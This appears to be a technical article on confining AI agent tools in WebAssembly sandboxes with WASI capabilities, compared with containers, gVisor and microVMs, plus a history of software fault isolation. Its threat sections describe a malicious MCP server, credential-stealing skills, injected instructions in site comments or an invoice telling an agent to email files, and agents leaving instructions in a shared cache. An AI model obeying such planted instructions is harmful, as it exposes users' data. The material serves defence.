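# Running AI Agent Tools and Plugins in WebAssembly Sandboxes with WASI Capabilities

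## What a WebAssembly sandbox is and what agent tools need from it

WebAssembly (Wasm) is a binary instruction format. Compilers for Rust, C, Go and other languages produce it, and a runtime executes it on almost any machine. A Wasm program can access only its own memory and the functions that the software running it provides. Browsers have used this confinement since 2017 to run code from any website a person visits. AI agents are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. Their developers now use the same confinement to run tools from unknown publishers and scripts that a model has just written.

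According to Granados (2026), a model without tools can only list steps for a person to carry out by hand. Agents commonly reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems. An MCP server is a program that offers tools over the protocol. The July 2026 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) allows the language model to discover and call these tools automatically, but recommends human oversight.

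An MCP server on the user's own machine normally runs with all of that user's privileges. People often start one with a command such as `npx` or `uvx`, which downloads a package and runs it. Microsoft's *What is Wassette?* describes these inherited privileges as the fundamental issue with current MCP servers. Microsoft is promoting its own alternative there, but the protocol's maintainers describe the same danger in Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*. Their example is a startup command that runs a package and then uploads the user's private SSH key, a file used to log in to remote machines. The guidance recommends, but does not require, that clients run local servers in a sandbox with minimal default privileges, so a client can meet the mandatory rules while running every server unconfined.

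An invoice tool might read each invoice in a folder, fetch exchange rates from one web host, convert every amount to euros and return the total. It needs read access to that folder and permission to contact that host. When it runs as an ordinary local server, it can also read the user's SSH keys, overwrite any document the user owns, start other programs and send data to any address on the internet.

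### Three sources of harm

Harm can come from a malicious tool, hostile input to a benign tool, or faulty code that the model wrote. A sandbox helps against all three, but to different degrees.

The best-known malicious tool is `postmark-mcp`, a package for sending email through the Postmark delivery service. The Hacker News (2025) reported it as the first malicious MCP server in the wild. An impostor copied Postmark's official code and published it under the same name on npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. According to Koi, the security firm that found the attack, fifteen versions worked flawlessly. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025, added one line that sent the attacker a blind copy of every email.

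A sandbox would have done little to stop that line. The package's job was to send email through Postmark, so any workable set of permissions would have allowed the extra recipient. A sandbox protects better against the theft of data that a tool has no reason to touch. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* described a campaign in which attackers cloned AI skills (add-ons that teach an agent a particular job) and later added code that stole credentials. One family of these skills was downloaded 1.7 million times. An invoice tool that can open only the invoice folder cannot read credentials in other folders.

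A tool that isn't malicious can do similar damage when an attacker controls its input. Trend Micro's *Using Containers to Secure Your MCP Infrastructure* demonstrates this with the Playwright MCP server, which lets an agent operate a web browser. Through the server, the researchers requested `/etc/passwd`, the file that lists the accounts on a Unix system. They ran the server in a container, an isolated environment with its own file system. Without that isolation, any attacker with access to the server could have requested the user's local files.

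Hostile text can also cause harm through the agent that reads it. WebMCP lets websites offer tools to visiting agents, and Manic (2026), in *The WebMCP Tools You Expose To Agents*, warns that user comments on a site can carry instructions that an agent cannot distinguish from the site owner's. Similarly, a supplier could write a sentence into an invoice telling the agent to email the whole folder to a stranger. The confined invoice tool cannot send email, but the agent that reads its output may well have an email tool, which confining the invoice tool does not restrict.

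Faulty code can do harm without an attacker. In September 2026, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, which are folder entries that lead to folders elsewhere. A deletion that follows a junction can remove files far from where it started. A model that writes the invoice tool on the spot could make the same mistake in a clean-up step. If the tool's only file access is permission to read the invoice folder, that step fails and the files survive. Confinement probably works best against this kind of harm, because nobody designed the faulty code to get around its limits.

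### How a module runs

The host is the program that embeds the runtime, and the guest is the WebAssembly code it runs. For the invoice tool, the host could be an MCP server, and the guest would be the code that reads and adds up the invoices.

A developer compiles the source code into a module, which contains the program's instructions, a list of exports (the functions the module offers), and a list of imports (the functions it needs from outside). According to WebAssembly's *Security*, a module must declare every function it can reach, along with its type, at load time. The runtime checks the module and usually translates it into machine code for the host machine's processor.

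Next the host creates an instance, a running copy of the module with its own memory. The host must supply something for every import on the list, or instantiation fails. A function that the host supplies is called a host function. It is part of the host's own code and runs with the host's privileges. In the invoice tool, a host function might take a currency name and return today's exchange rate.

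The host can now call an export, such as a function named `total`. Core WebAssembly functions exchange little more than numbers, so longer data passes through linear memory, the single block of bytes that the guest can read and write. The host copies the text of an invoice into this block and passes its position and length to the guest. The guest cannot address bytes outside the block, so it cannot access the host's passwords and other data.

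The WebAssembly developers' documentation of the JavaScript interface includes a small example in which a module imports two functions and exports one, `f`. The host, a web page, supplies one function that prints "hello," and another that prints "world!". The module calls the first import as soon as the instance starts, and calls the second only when the page calls `f`. The module contains no code for printing, so if the page supplied two empty functions instead, the same module would run and print nothing.

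The core WebAssembly specification deliberately leaves all contact with the surroundings to the embedder, meaning the host, as W3C's *WebAssembly JavaScript Interface* explains. An ordinary program opens a file by making a system call, a direct request to the operating system. WebAssembly has instructions for arithmetic, memory access, branches and function calls, but none for system calls. An instance can therefore do only what its linked interfaces make available, according to *Security*, in the documentation for Wasmtime, a widely used runtime.

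A guest with no imports can therefore only read its arguments and memory, calculate, and return a result. It can still loop forever, so the host has to limit its running time. An invoice tool can be useful without imports if the host reads the folder, fetches the rates and passes both in. This is the safest design where it is practical. If the host instead supplies a function that runs any shell command, the guest regains nearly all the access that the sandbox removed.

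### WASI, components and capabilities

The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) standardises common host functions, including those for files, network connections, clocks and random numbers. Developers could write these by hand for every tool, but each new function could introduce errors. The invoice tool can open a file through its programming language's normal library, and the runtime checks whether the host has granted access to that file.

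A component is a WebAssembly binary with a typed interface, so it can exchange text, lists and records directly. *The Road to Component Model 1.0* (Gregory, 2026) describes the Component Model as a specification on top of core WebAssembly that defines the types, binary format, interface language and calling conventions. Components share no memory, so a vulnerability in one gives no direct access to the memory of another (youngju.dev, 2026). The invoice tool could keep its PDF parser, the part most exposed to hostile files, in a separate component. A malicious invoice could then make the parser return wrong amounts, but it could not read the memory of the rest of the tool.

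Developers describe these interfaces in a small language called WIT. A world is a WIT description of everything that a component imports and exports. The invoice tool's world would import the interfaces for files and HTTP requests and export `total`. The component binary contains this description, so a reviewer can inspect it before running anything. An update that added an import for raw network sockets would stand out. But the standard interfaces do not name the invoice folder or the exchange-rate site, so the host has to set those narrower limits.

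Ambient authority is power that a program has merely because a certain user runs it. Ordinary Linux and Windows programs have it, including the invoice tool when it runs as a plain local server. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it, such as an open handle on the invoice folder. According to WASI's *Security*, code under WASI has no ambient authority, so a component without a network import cannot open a socket, even if the host process can. The same document ranks this above typical operating system process isolation. That is a fair comparison of default permissions, but the protection also depends on a correct runtime and a host that grants little access.

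Microsoft uses this arrangement in Wassette, an MCP server that runs components as tools. In Microsoft's demonstration, the GitHub Copilot agent loaded a component for fetching web pages, and the user asked for a summary of a post on a Microsoft site. The component could not contact the site until the user approved that single domain. The invoice tool would need the same approval for its exchange-rate site. Microsoft acknowledged that agents sometimes needed an extra prompt before they dealt with a permission error.

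This design draws on two older ideas, software fault isolation and object capabilities. Software fault isolation, from the early 1990s, confines untrusted code within a shared process by compiling or rewriting it so that it cannot leave its own memory region. WebAssembly's developers say that fault isolation techniques separate a module from the host runtime. Object capabilities grew out of research on operating systems and programming languages that began in the 1960s. Under this model, a program can act only on objects to which it holds a reference. WASI applies this principle to files and other system resources, with some compromises.

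### Versions and unfinished work

Browsers began supporting WebAssembly in 2017, with JavaScript providing its host functions. WASI followed in 2019 and gave programs outside the browser a common interface. Its early form, now WASI 0.1, resembles POSIX, the traditional Unix programming interface, and works with plain modules. The host opens certain directories, called preopens, before the module starts, and the module can reach files only through them. WASI's *Releases* classifies 0.1 as legacy, but more runtimes support it than support 0.2, and many production systems still use it.

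WASI 0.2, released at the end of January 2024, rebuilt the interfaces on components and WIT. Each kind of access became a separate import that a host could supply or withhold. WASI 0.3.0 came out on 11 June 2026, about seven months after the completion date projected in WASI's *Roadmap*. *WASI 0.3 Launched* (Hayes and Wuyts, 2026) explains its main change, which concerns asynchronous operations, those that a program starts and then waits for. The runtime now manages the waiting for all components, instead of each component managing its own as in 0.2.

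Suppose the invoice tool sends its requests for exchange rates through a second component that logs them. Under WASI 0.2, the logging component could not forward the host's signal that a reply had arrived, so it had to keep checking for the reply. WASI's developers call this the sandwich problem. Under 0.3, the signal reaches the invoice tool no matter how many components are in between. Version 0.3 also removed the network handle that 0.2 programs passed into each network operation. The host now grants network access to the whole component, which simplifies the code but departs slightly from the strict capability model.

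The largest piece of unfinished work in late 2026 was Component Model 1.0, a stable and formally specified version. Gregory reports that it requires native support in at least two browser engines. Its designers also plan a new calling convention, because the current one makes the host request memory from the receiving component separately for each element of a returned list. WASI 1.0 cannot come before Component Model 1.0, and the final two phases of WASI's standardisation process are still undefined.

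According to Wasmtime's *Wasm Proposals*, the Component Model has not reached phase 4, the penultimate stage of WebAssembly standardisation, although Wasmtime enables it by default. Wasmtime's developers fuzz some shapes of component, running large numbers of randomly generated cases to find bugs, but they have not yet built the thorough random generation for components that they have for core modules. This gap matters for security because the code that handles components is part of the trusted computing base, which is all the code that must be correct for the isolation to hold.

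Thread support was also incomplete. According to Rust's *wasm32-wasip3*, in September 2026 a Rust program for WASI 0.3 got an error when it tried to start a thread. The developers expected to finish the feature by the end of the year. Wasmtime leaves component threading off by default. The invoice tool doesn't need threads, but a tool that processes large images in parallel cannot rely on them yet.

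Existing programs have kept working through these changes. Wasmtime has run 0.3 components by default since version 46, while most other toolchains still target 0.2. Runtimes that support 0.3, including Wasmtime, also run 0.2 components, so a developer can build the invoice tool for 0.2 and move it to 0.3 later.

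## Deciding whether a tool can run in WebAssembly

WebAssembly suits programs that mostly calculate and need only a few files or web hosts, but not programs that start other programs. This difference is enough to decide most cases. A currency converter can run in WebAssembly, but a coding agent that runs `git`, `npm` and a test suite needs a Linux system, and a small virtual machine is usually the best place to run it. Whether a short script can run in WebAssembly depends on whether its language and libraries have WebAssembly builds.

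Many existing tools cannot run in WebAssembly without changes. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) describes SandScope, a scanner for MCP tools that runs portable tools under WASI but has to run the rest natively, where they need an operating system sandbox.

### What each boundary shares with the host

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls files, memory and devices, and handles system calls. A program in a container has its own file system but still sends its system calls to the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let hostile code escape the container. According to manveerc's *AI agent sandboxing in 2026*, this shared kernel is why ordinary containers cannot safely hold agents that write and run arbitrary code. The container software must also be correct. In 2025, three flaws in runc, the program that starts most containers, allowed code to escape to the host.

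gVisor puts a second kernel, called the Sentry, between the container and the host. The Sentry is an ordinary program that answers most system calls itself. When it needs the host kernel, for example to read a disk, it sends only a restricted and filtered request, according to Docker. Most Linux programs run unchanged, although one that depends on an unusual system call may fail.

A microVM is a small virtual machine with few emulated devices. It has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel must still get past the hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines from the host.

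A WebAssembly guest has no kernel of its own and reaches the host's kernel only through host functions.

| Boundary | What it shares with the host | What runs unchanged | What must be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The kernel, through most system calls | Nearly all Linux programs | Host kernel and container software |
| Container with gVisor | The kernel, through a few filtered calls | Most Linux programs | The Sentry and the part of the host kernel it uses |
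| MicroVM | Hardware, through a hypervisor | Nearly all Linux programs, including some that need their own kernel | Hypervisor, virtual devices and processor |
| WebAssembly | A process and the functions the host supplies | Programs already compiled to WebAssembly, if the host supplies their imports | Runtime, its compiler and every host function |

The table does not rank the boundaries. A WebAssembly guest without imports has a smaller attack surface than a virtual machine with a disk and a network card, but one carelessly written host function can undo that advantage. The boundaries also differ in how finely they divide permissions. All code inside a container or virtual machine can normally use the folders and network access given to that container or machine, while a WebAssembly host can give one component access to the invoice folder and another access to the exchange-rate site.

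### Matching the boundary to the work

WebAssembly should be the default for a self-contained function or plugin if the developer has the source code or the publisher supplies a component. The developer must also check what the code needs from outside the sandbox. As of November 2026, six WASI interfaces were in phase 3, the most advanced phase any proposal had reached: files, sockets, HTTP, command-line programs, clocks and random numbers. A function that needs only these is a good candidate. A microVM could run it too, but the host would have to start and maintain a Linux system for one small function.

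When a publisher supplies only a native program, gVisor or a microVM can sandbox it without porting. *Sandboxing technologies* describes ordinary containers as suitable only for trusted applications. That is sensible advice for code from unknown publishers, but a container still helps when a tool from a trustworthy publisher handles untrusted input, as in Trend Micro's test of the Playwright server.

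A short script that a model has just written often needs even less than a plugin. *Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026) describes ToolPro, a system in which a model writes a small program that calls a web service several times, instead of requesting each call separately. The service runs the program in WebAssembly, and the program must make every call through a single host function. If the program fails halfway and is rerun, the host returns the recorded results of any changes it has already made, so a script that sends payment reminders would not send the same reminder twice. If repeated attempts to repair the program fail, ToolPro goes back to making the calls one at a time.

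This works well because the script needs no files, sockets or other programs. A script that imports a large scientific library or calls a command-line tool may need features that WebAssembly lacks, in which case gVisor or a microVM is the better choice. An ordinary container is a poor fallback because nobody has reviewed the code before it runs.

A coding session demands much more. Agentic AI Foundation's *The Sandbox as an Agent Primitive* (2026) describes an agent that clones a repository, installs dependencies, edits files, runs tests and starts a development server. The foundation's OpenSandbox project creates a Docker container or a Kubernetes workload for such a session. The documentation for clawk, a tool that gives coding agents a virtual machine, also lists system tools that expect a real machine and, on suitable hardware, Docker itself.

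The main obstacle to using WebAssembly here is that a typical session starts dozens of native programs, many of which start others, and the agent cannot predict which ones a project will need. The server is a smaller obstacle because WASI 0.3 lets a component listen for connections and has a standard world for HTTP servers.

Companies that run coding agents have generally isolated them with something other than WebAssembly. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who follows sandboxing closely, Anthropic uses gVisor for Claude.ai, the operating system's own sandbox for Claude Code on a user's machine, and a full virtual machine for Claude Cowork. Adwankar examined a cloud session of Claude Code from inside and found that it ran in a Firecracker microVM with its own kernel (*The box an agent runs in*). Docker's hosted sandboxes for coding agents also use microVMs (InfoQ, *Docker Cloud Sandboxes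 Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud*, 2026).

### What WASI still lacks

The most serious gap for command-line tools is that WASI doesn't let them start other processes, and no active WASI proposal covers this. A C program that calls `fork`, the Unix function for creating a process, usually fails to build. In languages whose standard library still includes a function for starting processes, the program may build and then fail when it calls that function. If the invoice tool extracts text by starting a separate PDF program, its developer has to replace that step with a PDF library compiled into the tool.

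WASIX, an extension outside the WASI standard, adds `fork`, subprocesses and threads. It can save a lot of porting work, but a tool built with it runs only on runtimes that support WASIX. Any program the tool starts must also be compiled to WebAssembly, so the tool still can't run an ordinary `git` binary.

Threads are closer to completion. A Rust program that uses them can compile for WASI 0.3 without errors and still fail when it runs. According to Rust's documentation, threads do work with an experimental C library and a Wasmtime option. According to *PEP 816*, which sets the rules for Python's WASI support, some form of threading was expected in WASI 0.3.1. *The Async Component Model* (Bratschi-Kaye, 2026) still described threads as a future feature on 1 December 2026, when version 0.3.3 was already out.

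WASI's first threads will be cooperative, meaning each one runs until it yields to another. They should make many programs portable to WebAssembly, but they will not spread a calculation over several processor cores. Preemptive threads, which the system can interrupt, come later on WASI's roadmap. WebAssembly also has an older threads feature based on shared memory, but Wasmtime's developers warn that it does not work well with the runtime's resource limits. A host that needs parallel work now can start several instances and give each a share of the input.

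Native extensions cause problems even in languages that seem portable. A Python package may contain C code compiled for a particular processor, and that code needs a separate WebAssembly build. The problem often appears as a missing package or a failed import, even though the script is correct. According to *State of WASI support for CPython* (2026), in March 2026 Python had no platform tag for WASI, the label an installer uses to recognise a suitable build, and code built with one version of the WASI development kit could not reliably link with code built with another.

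Access to graphics processors and other accelerators is at an early stage. WASI's proposals for machine learning (wasi-nn) and WebGPU, a standard interface to graphics processors, are both in phase 2. Isom and Berger reported in June 2026 that they were moving the WebGPU interface to WASI 0.3 and working towards passing the official conformance tests (*The Future of wasi-gfx and wasi:webgpu*). A program written for a vendor's own GPU library will not build for WASI without changes. A CPU-only version, if one exists, may run, but slowly.

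In *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (October 2026), Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues wanted to run existing image-recognition models in WebAssembly, inside a protected area of an Arm processor. They wrote that WASI's limited support for such workloads left them "gravely restricted". The wasi-nn interface expects the guest to hand a complete model to a machine-learning framework on the host. This did not fit their models, which used ONNX, a common format that describes a model as a set of standard operations.

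One workaround was to translate each model into C and compile the C to WebAssembly. The translator supported only about half of the ONNX operations, and the models could not use a GPU. On ordinary Linux, processing one image took 387 microseconds in WebAssembly, compared with 201 in native code.

Some of the difficulty came from the study's unusual setting. The protected area does not allow threads and has strict memory limits, and the runtime supported only the oldest version of WASI. The mismatch with wasi-nn is a more general problem. It matters little to the many agent tools that call a model over HTTP, but it would affect a tool that reads scanned invoices with a local model. In that case, the host could run the model itself and give the tool one function that takes an image and returns text.

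### Running a whole Linux system inside WebAssembly

One way around the gaps is to compile an emulator to WebAssembly instead of compiling each tool. In November 2026, Willison and the research lab Prime Radiant released a prototype that does this, described in *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026). It runs Alpine Linux in Node.js on v86, an x86 PC emulator compiled to WebAssembly. The coding agent runs on the user's machine and sends its commands to the emulated system.

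Linux running in the v86 emulator supplies the processes and threads that WASI lacks, and programs need no porting. In *v86 Sandbox Evaluation*, an independent test of the emulator for agent work, `git clone`, `npm install`, Node.js and Python all worked. But v86 emulates only a 32-bit machine, at about the level of a Pentium 4 according to Pkg Stats' *v86*. It can't run packages that exist only as 64-bit programs, or work that needs a GPU.

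Programs also run much more slowly in v86. As a program runs, v86 translates its machine code into WebAssembly, which Node.js then translates into machine code for the real processor. A long test suite can take many times longer than it would natively. Starting the system takes 20 to 25 seconds, or 2 to 3 from a saved state. Willison's other two prototypes use Apple's containers and the QEMU virtual machine software behind the same interface, so a user who finds v86 too slow can switch sandboxes without changing the agent.

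The user chooses which folders to mount in the emulated system for these Linux programs, and whether each is read-only. The network is closed by default, but an optional proxy can open it to a list of approved hosts. The proxy can also add a secret key to requests for a particular host, so that code in the sandbox can use the key without receiving it. WASI plays no part in controlling what the programs can access.

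Mounts resemble WASI's preopens, but they apply to the whole Linux system. A package that `npm` has just downloaded can access the same project folder and approved hosts as the test runner. Willison's example mounts the project as writable, so a malicious package could place a script in the project's `.git/hooks` folder. The user's own copy of Git might later run that script outside the sandbox. Mounting a copy of the project and reviewing the changes before merging them would prevent this.

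The trusted computing base also includes the JavaScript that provides the emulated disk and network. This JavaScript runs in Node.js with the user's privileges, much like a large set of host functions. Hostile code that takes over the emulated Linux kernel is still inside WebAssembly, but it can attack this JavaScript.

O'Shei (2026), in *External sandboxes split agent reasoning from execution*, objects to the whole pattern on practical grounds, because test suites often need databases and internal services. When the tests fail without them, developers are tempted to open the network until little isolation remains. For example, the instructions in the *v86 Sandbox Evaluation* change the network software so that the emulated system can reach services on the host, which opens every local port, not just the one a test needs. Running a test database with invented data inside the sandbox is safer.

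### When to put WebAssembly inside a virtual machine

Running the WebAssembly runtime inside a virtual machine makes sense when a host runs tools from several publishers, or for several customers, and a flaw in the runtime would expose something valuable. WebAssembly separates the tools and gives each its own permissions. If a tool breaks out of the runtime, it can reach only what the virtual machine contains. Customers' secrets should therefore stay outside the virtual machine, or at least each customer should have a separate virtual machine.

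WebAssembly is also a convenient inner layer because it needs no special hardware support. Willison asked Claude Code to test a microVM product in a cloud session that was already running in a Firecracker microVM. The session had no access to hardware virtualisation, so the product could not start another microVM inside it. A WebAssembly runtime can start there like any other program.

gVisor is an alternative when the inner code is an unmodified Linux program. Kingscote (2026), in *Sandboxing and AI*, prefers nested defences with gVisor inside a monitored Kubernetes system, which manages containers across many machines.

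The outer layer need not slow a tool much. In a set of numerical programs, Vandenberghe and colleagues found that moving WebAssembly into the protected area added about 1% to the running time, while using WebAssembly there instead of native code added 22%. The 1% figure is only a rough guide here because a protected area is not a virtual machine. A virtual machine also takes memory and needs its own updates. For one local tool with narrow permissions, a well-maintained runtime is probably enough.

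Extra layers do not help with channels that the sandboxes share. Willison quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green on agents in separate sandboxes leaving each other instructions in a shared package cache. Each customer or project needs its own cache, or one that agents cannot write to.

### The invoice tool and a test-running agent

The invoice tool should run in WebAssembly because WASI covers the access it needs and the tool doesn't need to start another program. Its developer has to find a PDF library that compiles to WebAssembly. If no such library exists, the host can extract the text in a separate sandbox and pass it to the tool. A company that processes invoices for many customers should also run each customer's WebAssembly runtime in its own virtual machine.

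An agent that runs a project's tests should do so in a microVM with a copy of the project, a test database and a proxy that allows access only to the package registries it needs. If microVMs are unavailable, gVisor is a reasonable second choice, provided the project runs on it. The emulated Linux system is worth trying for small projects on a machine that has only Node.js. Plugins from strangers can run in WebAssembly inside the microVM, which prevents a plugin that formats test reports, for example, from reading the source code.

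## How compiled code is confined to its own memory

A WebAssembly guest usually runs in the same process as its host. An invoice tool's data may therefore be a few gigabytes away from the host's passwords in memory, and ordinary machine code could read those passwords with a single instruction. The runtime prevents this by limiting which addresses the guest's instructions can access and where its jumps can land. Both techniques come from software fault isolation.

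### Masked addresses

In *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation*, Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues (1993) looked for a way to run untrusted extensions with little overhead. One of their examples was POSTGRES, a database that let users load their own C functions for data such as polygons. A faulty function could corrupt the database. Running each function in a separate process would have contained the damage, but a call between processes often took 100 to 1,000 times as long as an ordinary function call.

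Each extension ran in the database's process and had one range of addresses for its code and another for its data. All addresses in a range had the same upper bits. Before any store or jump whose target was not known in advance, the compiler inserted two instructions that replaced the target's upper bits with those of the permitted range.

Suppose an extension's data occupies the 32-bit addresses that begin with the hexadecimal digits `2A`. A bug makes the extension write to `7F001234`, which belongs to the database. The inserted instructions change the address to `2A001234`, so the extension overwrites its own data instead. It may now produce wrong results, but the database is intact. A slower variant checked the upper bits instead of changing them and stopped the program if they were wrong, which helped developers find the faulty instruction.

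Hostile code could try to jump straight to the store, skipping the two instructions that mask its address. To prevent this, the compiler reserved a few processor registers for masked addresses, and the extension's other code could not change them. The store therefore used an address inside the permitted range wherever a jump landed.

A verifier checked the machine code at load time and rejected any module that broke these rules. As long as the verifier was correct, a compiler mistake could stop a module from loading but could not let it escape. An extension could leave its code range only through a table of approved entry points. It also had to send its system calls to trusted code, which decided whether to allow them, much as a WebAssembly host function can.

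By default, the scheme confined only writes and jumps, so a malicious extension could still read the database's memory. The compiler could prevent this by also masking every read, but that slowed programs considerably more.

### Native Client

McCamant and Morrisett pointed out in *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture* that the 1993 technique worked only on processors with simple, regular instructions. Instructions on the x86 processors in most PCs vary in length, so a jump into the middle of one can make the processor execute the remaining bytes as a different instruction, perhaps a system call that the verifier never checked.

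Google's Native Client, a browser plugin for running x86 machine code from websites, divided code into 32-byte blocks and allowed no instruction to cross a block boundary (Yee, Sehr and colleagues, 2009). Before each jump to a computed address, the compiler inserted an instruction that cleared the last five bits of the address, so the jump could land only at the start of a block. A validator could then read the code from the beginning and find every instruction that could run.

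Native Client's validator rejected system calls and the normal instruction for returning from a function, because that instruction reads its destination from memory, where another thread could change it after a check. Compiled code instead had to copy the return address into a register, mask it and jump to it. Native Client confined a module's reads and writes to one region of memory using segments, a hardware feature of 32-bit x86 processors.

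The validator checked the finished machine code, so the compiler did not have to be correct. The validator had fewer than 600 C statements, but early tests with random instructions and altered programs still exposed critical defects in it.

Native Client could no longer rely on segments on 64-bit processors. In *Adapting Software Fault Isolation to Contemporary CPU Architectures*, Sehr, Muth and colleagues gave each module a 4 GB region with 40 GB of inaccessible addresses on either side. Writing a 32-bit result to a register on these processors clears the register's upper half, so ordinary arithmetic often made a separate masking instruction unnecessary. The layout closely resembles WebAssembly's, but Native Client confined only writes and jumps. It protected the browser's secrets from reads by running modules in a separate process.

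### From machine code to bytecode

Native Client ran only in Chrome, and each module worked on only one type of processor. Lucco, Sharp and Wahbe had already combined software fault isolation with portable code for the Web in *Omniware*. WebAssembly brought this combination to all the major browsers. *Bringing the Web up to Speed with WebAssembly* (Haas, Rossberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a bytecode that contains no machine addresses. The runtime validates the bytecode in one pass, then translates it into machine code and adds the necessary protection.

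Two compilers are therefore involved. The tool's developer uses one, such as the Rust compiler, to produce the bytecode. This compiler does not have to be trustworthy, because the runtime validates the bytecode. The other compiler is part of the runtime and produces the machine code. It must treat memory indices as unsigned numbers, check the full address of each access, and remove a check only when the access is certain to be safe. Runtimes do not normally verify the machine code, so a mistake in this compiler can break the confinement.

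| Design | What the loader checks | What the design confines | Compiler that must be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wahbe and colleagues | Machine code | Writes and jumps, and reads at extra cost | None |
| Native Client, 32-bit x86 | Machine code | Reads, writes and jumps | None |
| Native Client, 64-bit x86 | Machine code | Writes and jumps | None |
| WebAssembly | Bytecode | Reads, writes and jumps | The runtime's own compiler |

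### Following one memory access

Suppose the invoice tool keeps each invoice as a record in linear memory, with the total 12 bytes from the start. To read a total, its bytecode uses `i32.load offset=12`, which loads a 32-bit integer. The offset, 12, is a constant in the instruction. The program computes the record's position, called the index, as it runs.

Both numbers count from the start of linear memory, so neither is a real address. The runtime stores the real starting address, the base, where the guest cannot change it. The load reads four bytes, so it is valid only if:

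index + 12 + 4 ≤ memory size

In a memory of 65,536 bytes, the largest valid index is 65,520. The simplest approach is for the runtime's compiler to put this comparison before the load. If the comparison fails, the guest traps, which means that it stops with an error that the host can handle. Otherwise the processor carries out the load, which on a 64-bit x86 machine can be a single instruction:

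`mov eax, [rbx + rdi + 12]`

Here `rbx` contains the base and `rdi` the index, and the total goes into `eax`. V8's *WebAssembly Out of Bounds Trap Handling* (2016), a design document for the engine in Chrome and Node.js, uses the same WebAssembly load as its example. At the time, V8 performed an explicit comparison for every access, and its developers wanted to remove these comparisons. They make a program take 1.2 to 1.8 times as long, according to Wasmtime's tuning guide.

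### How guard pages replace the check

The comparison is unnecessary if the runtime reserves enough addresses after the base. The index and the offset are both unsigned 32-bit numbers, so neither can exceed 2³² − 1. WebAssembly adds them without wrapping back to zero, so their sum is at most:

(2³² − 1) + (2³² − 1) = 2³³ − 2

Every access starts less than 8 GiB (2³³ bytes) after the base of the guest's memory, whatever numbers the guest computes. The runtime reserves 8 GiB of addresses for that memory and uses the operating system to block access to all of them except the part currently allocated to the guest, so the rest consists of guard pages. Reserving addresses uses almost no physical memory.

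If the invoice tool now uses an index that is too large, the load reaches a guard page and the processor raises a fault. The operating system reports the fault to the runtime, which turns it into a trap. This bounds check adds no instructions to the guest's code because the processor already checks page permissions on every access. A four-byte load that starts at the last possible position would extend two bytes beyond the 8 GiB, but it faults because its first byte is on a guard page.

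Guard pages block access only in whole pages, so the guest's memory must end at a page boundary. WebAssembly normally measures memory in units of 64 KiB, which Haas and colleagues chose to fit the page sizes of modern hardware. When the guest asks for more memory, the runtime unblocks more pages without having to move any data.

The runtime must also distinguish a guest's bad access from a fault in the host itself. In V8's design, the runtime first checks whether the thread was running WebAssembly code, then looks up the faulting instruction in a table of known WebAssembly memory accesses. If either check fails, the whole process crashes, because a fault elsewhere may mean the host's own memory is corrupt.

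A large reservation limits how many guests fit in one process. Most 64-bit systems give a process a 47-bit address space, or 128 TiB, so the maximum is:

2⁴⁷ ÷ 2³³ = 2¹⁴ = 16,384 regions of 8 GiB

The real number is a little lower because the host needs addresses too. V8's developers also proposed another 8 GiB of guard pages in front of each memory. These would catch a compiler bug that treated a large index as a negative number and so produced an address before the base. With 16 GiB per memory, the maximum falls to 8,192. (The design document gives 16,000, which appears to be a slip.)

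### Current defaults and 64-bit memories

Wasmtime reserves less than 8 GiB for each memory. In late 2026, its default on 64-bit machines was 4 GiB, with a 32 MiB guard region on each side. An index alone cannot go beyond 4 GiB, so the guard region after the memory only has to cover the offset. The compiler adds an explicit check for any offset larger than 32 MiB. Such offsets are rare because most offsets are distances within a small record. Each memory takes up 4,160 MiB of addresses, so about 32,000 fit in a 47-bit address space. Firefox does much the same, according to comments in its source code on Searchfox.

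A host can make the reservation smaller to fit more guests, and Wasmtime then compiles explicit checks into the code. Wasmtime also adds them if the host turns off fault handling or the module uses one-byte memory pages. They are the default on 32-bit machines, since a 4 GiB reservation would fill the address space. These settings affect speed, but the guest remains confined to its memory.

WebAssembly also has 64-bit memories, for programs that need more than 4 GiB. An index into one can be any number up to 2⁶⁴ − 1, but a process has only 2⁴⁷ addresses. The runtime cannot reserve every address the index could reach, so it has to check the index explicitly. A test in Firefox's source code on Searchfox covers a faulty check that used only the lower 32 bits of the index.

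Döllerer and Engelke recovered most of the lost speed with two levels of guard pages (*Performant Bounds Checking for 64-Bit WebAssembly*, 2024). Few agent tools need a 64-bit memory, however. A 32-bit memory is the better choice for the invoice tool and most plugins because it is faster and its checks are simpler.

### Where the guest's code can jump

Memory checks would be useless if the guest could jump past them or into the host's code. Unlike machine code, which can jump to any address, WebAssembly code cannot specify an address to jump to. It refers to functions by number, and a branch can only leave a block of code that surrounds it or restart a surrounding loop. A branch therefore cannot enter another function or land in the middle of an instruction.

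During validation, the runtime also tracks the type of every value. A 32-bit integer addition must receive two 32-bit integers, and a call must supply the arguments the function expects. If a module breaks these rules, the runtime rejects it before running any of its code.

A program sometimes chooses which function to call at run time. The invoice tool, for example, might have one function for PDF invoices and another for spreadsheets, and choose between them for each file. C represents this choice as a function pointer, and WebAssembly represents it as a position in a table of functions. When the call happens, the runtime checks that the position exists and that the function there has the type the call specifies. If either check fails, the guest traps.

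WebAssembly keeps return addresses, which tell the processor where to continue after a function ends, on a stack outside linear memory. In a classic attack on C programs, the attacker writes too much data into a buffer, overwrites the return address next to it and takes control of the program. This attack fails in WebAssembly because no store instruction can reach the return address. Native Client could only limit the damage by masking the address before each return.

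Haas and colleagues proved that these rules are sufficient for the language as they defined it. A valid program either runs forever, traps, or finishes with values of the right types, and never reaches an undefined state. The proof does not cover the compiler in any particular runtime.

### Memory bugs inside the guest

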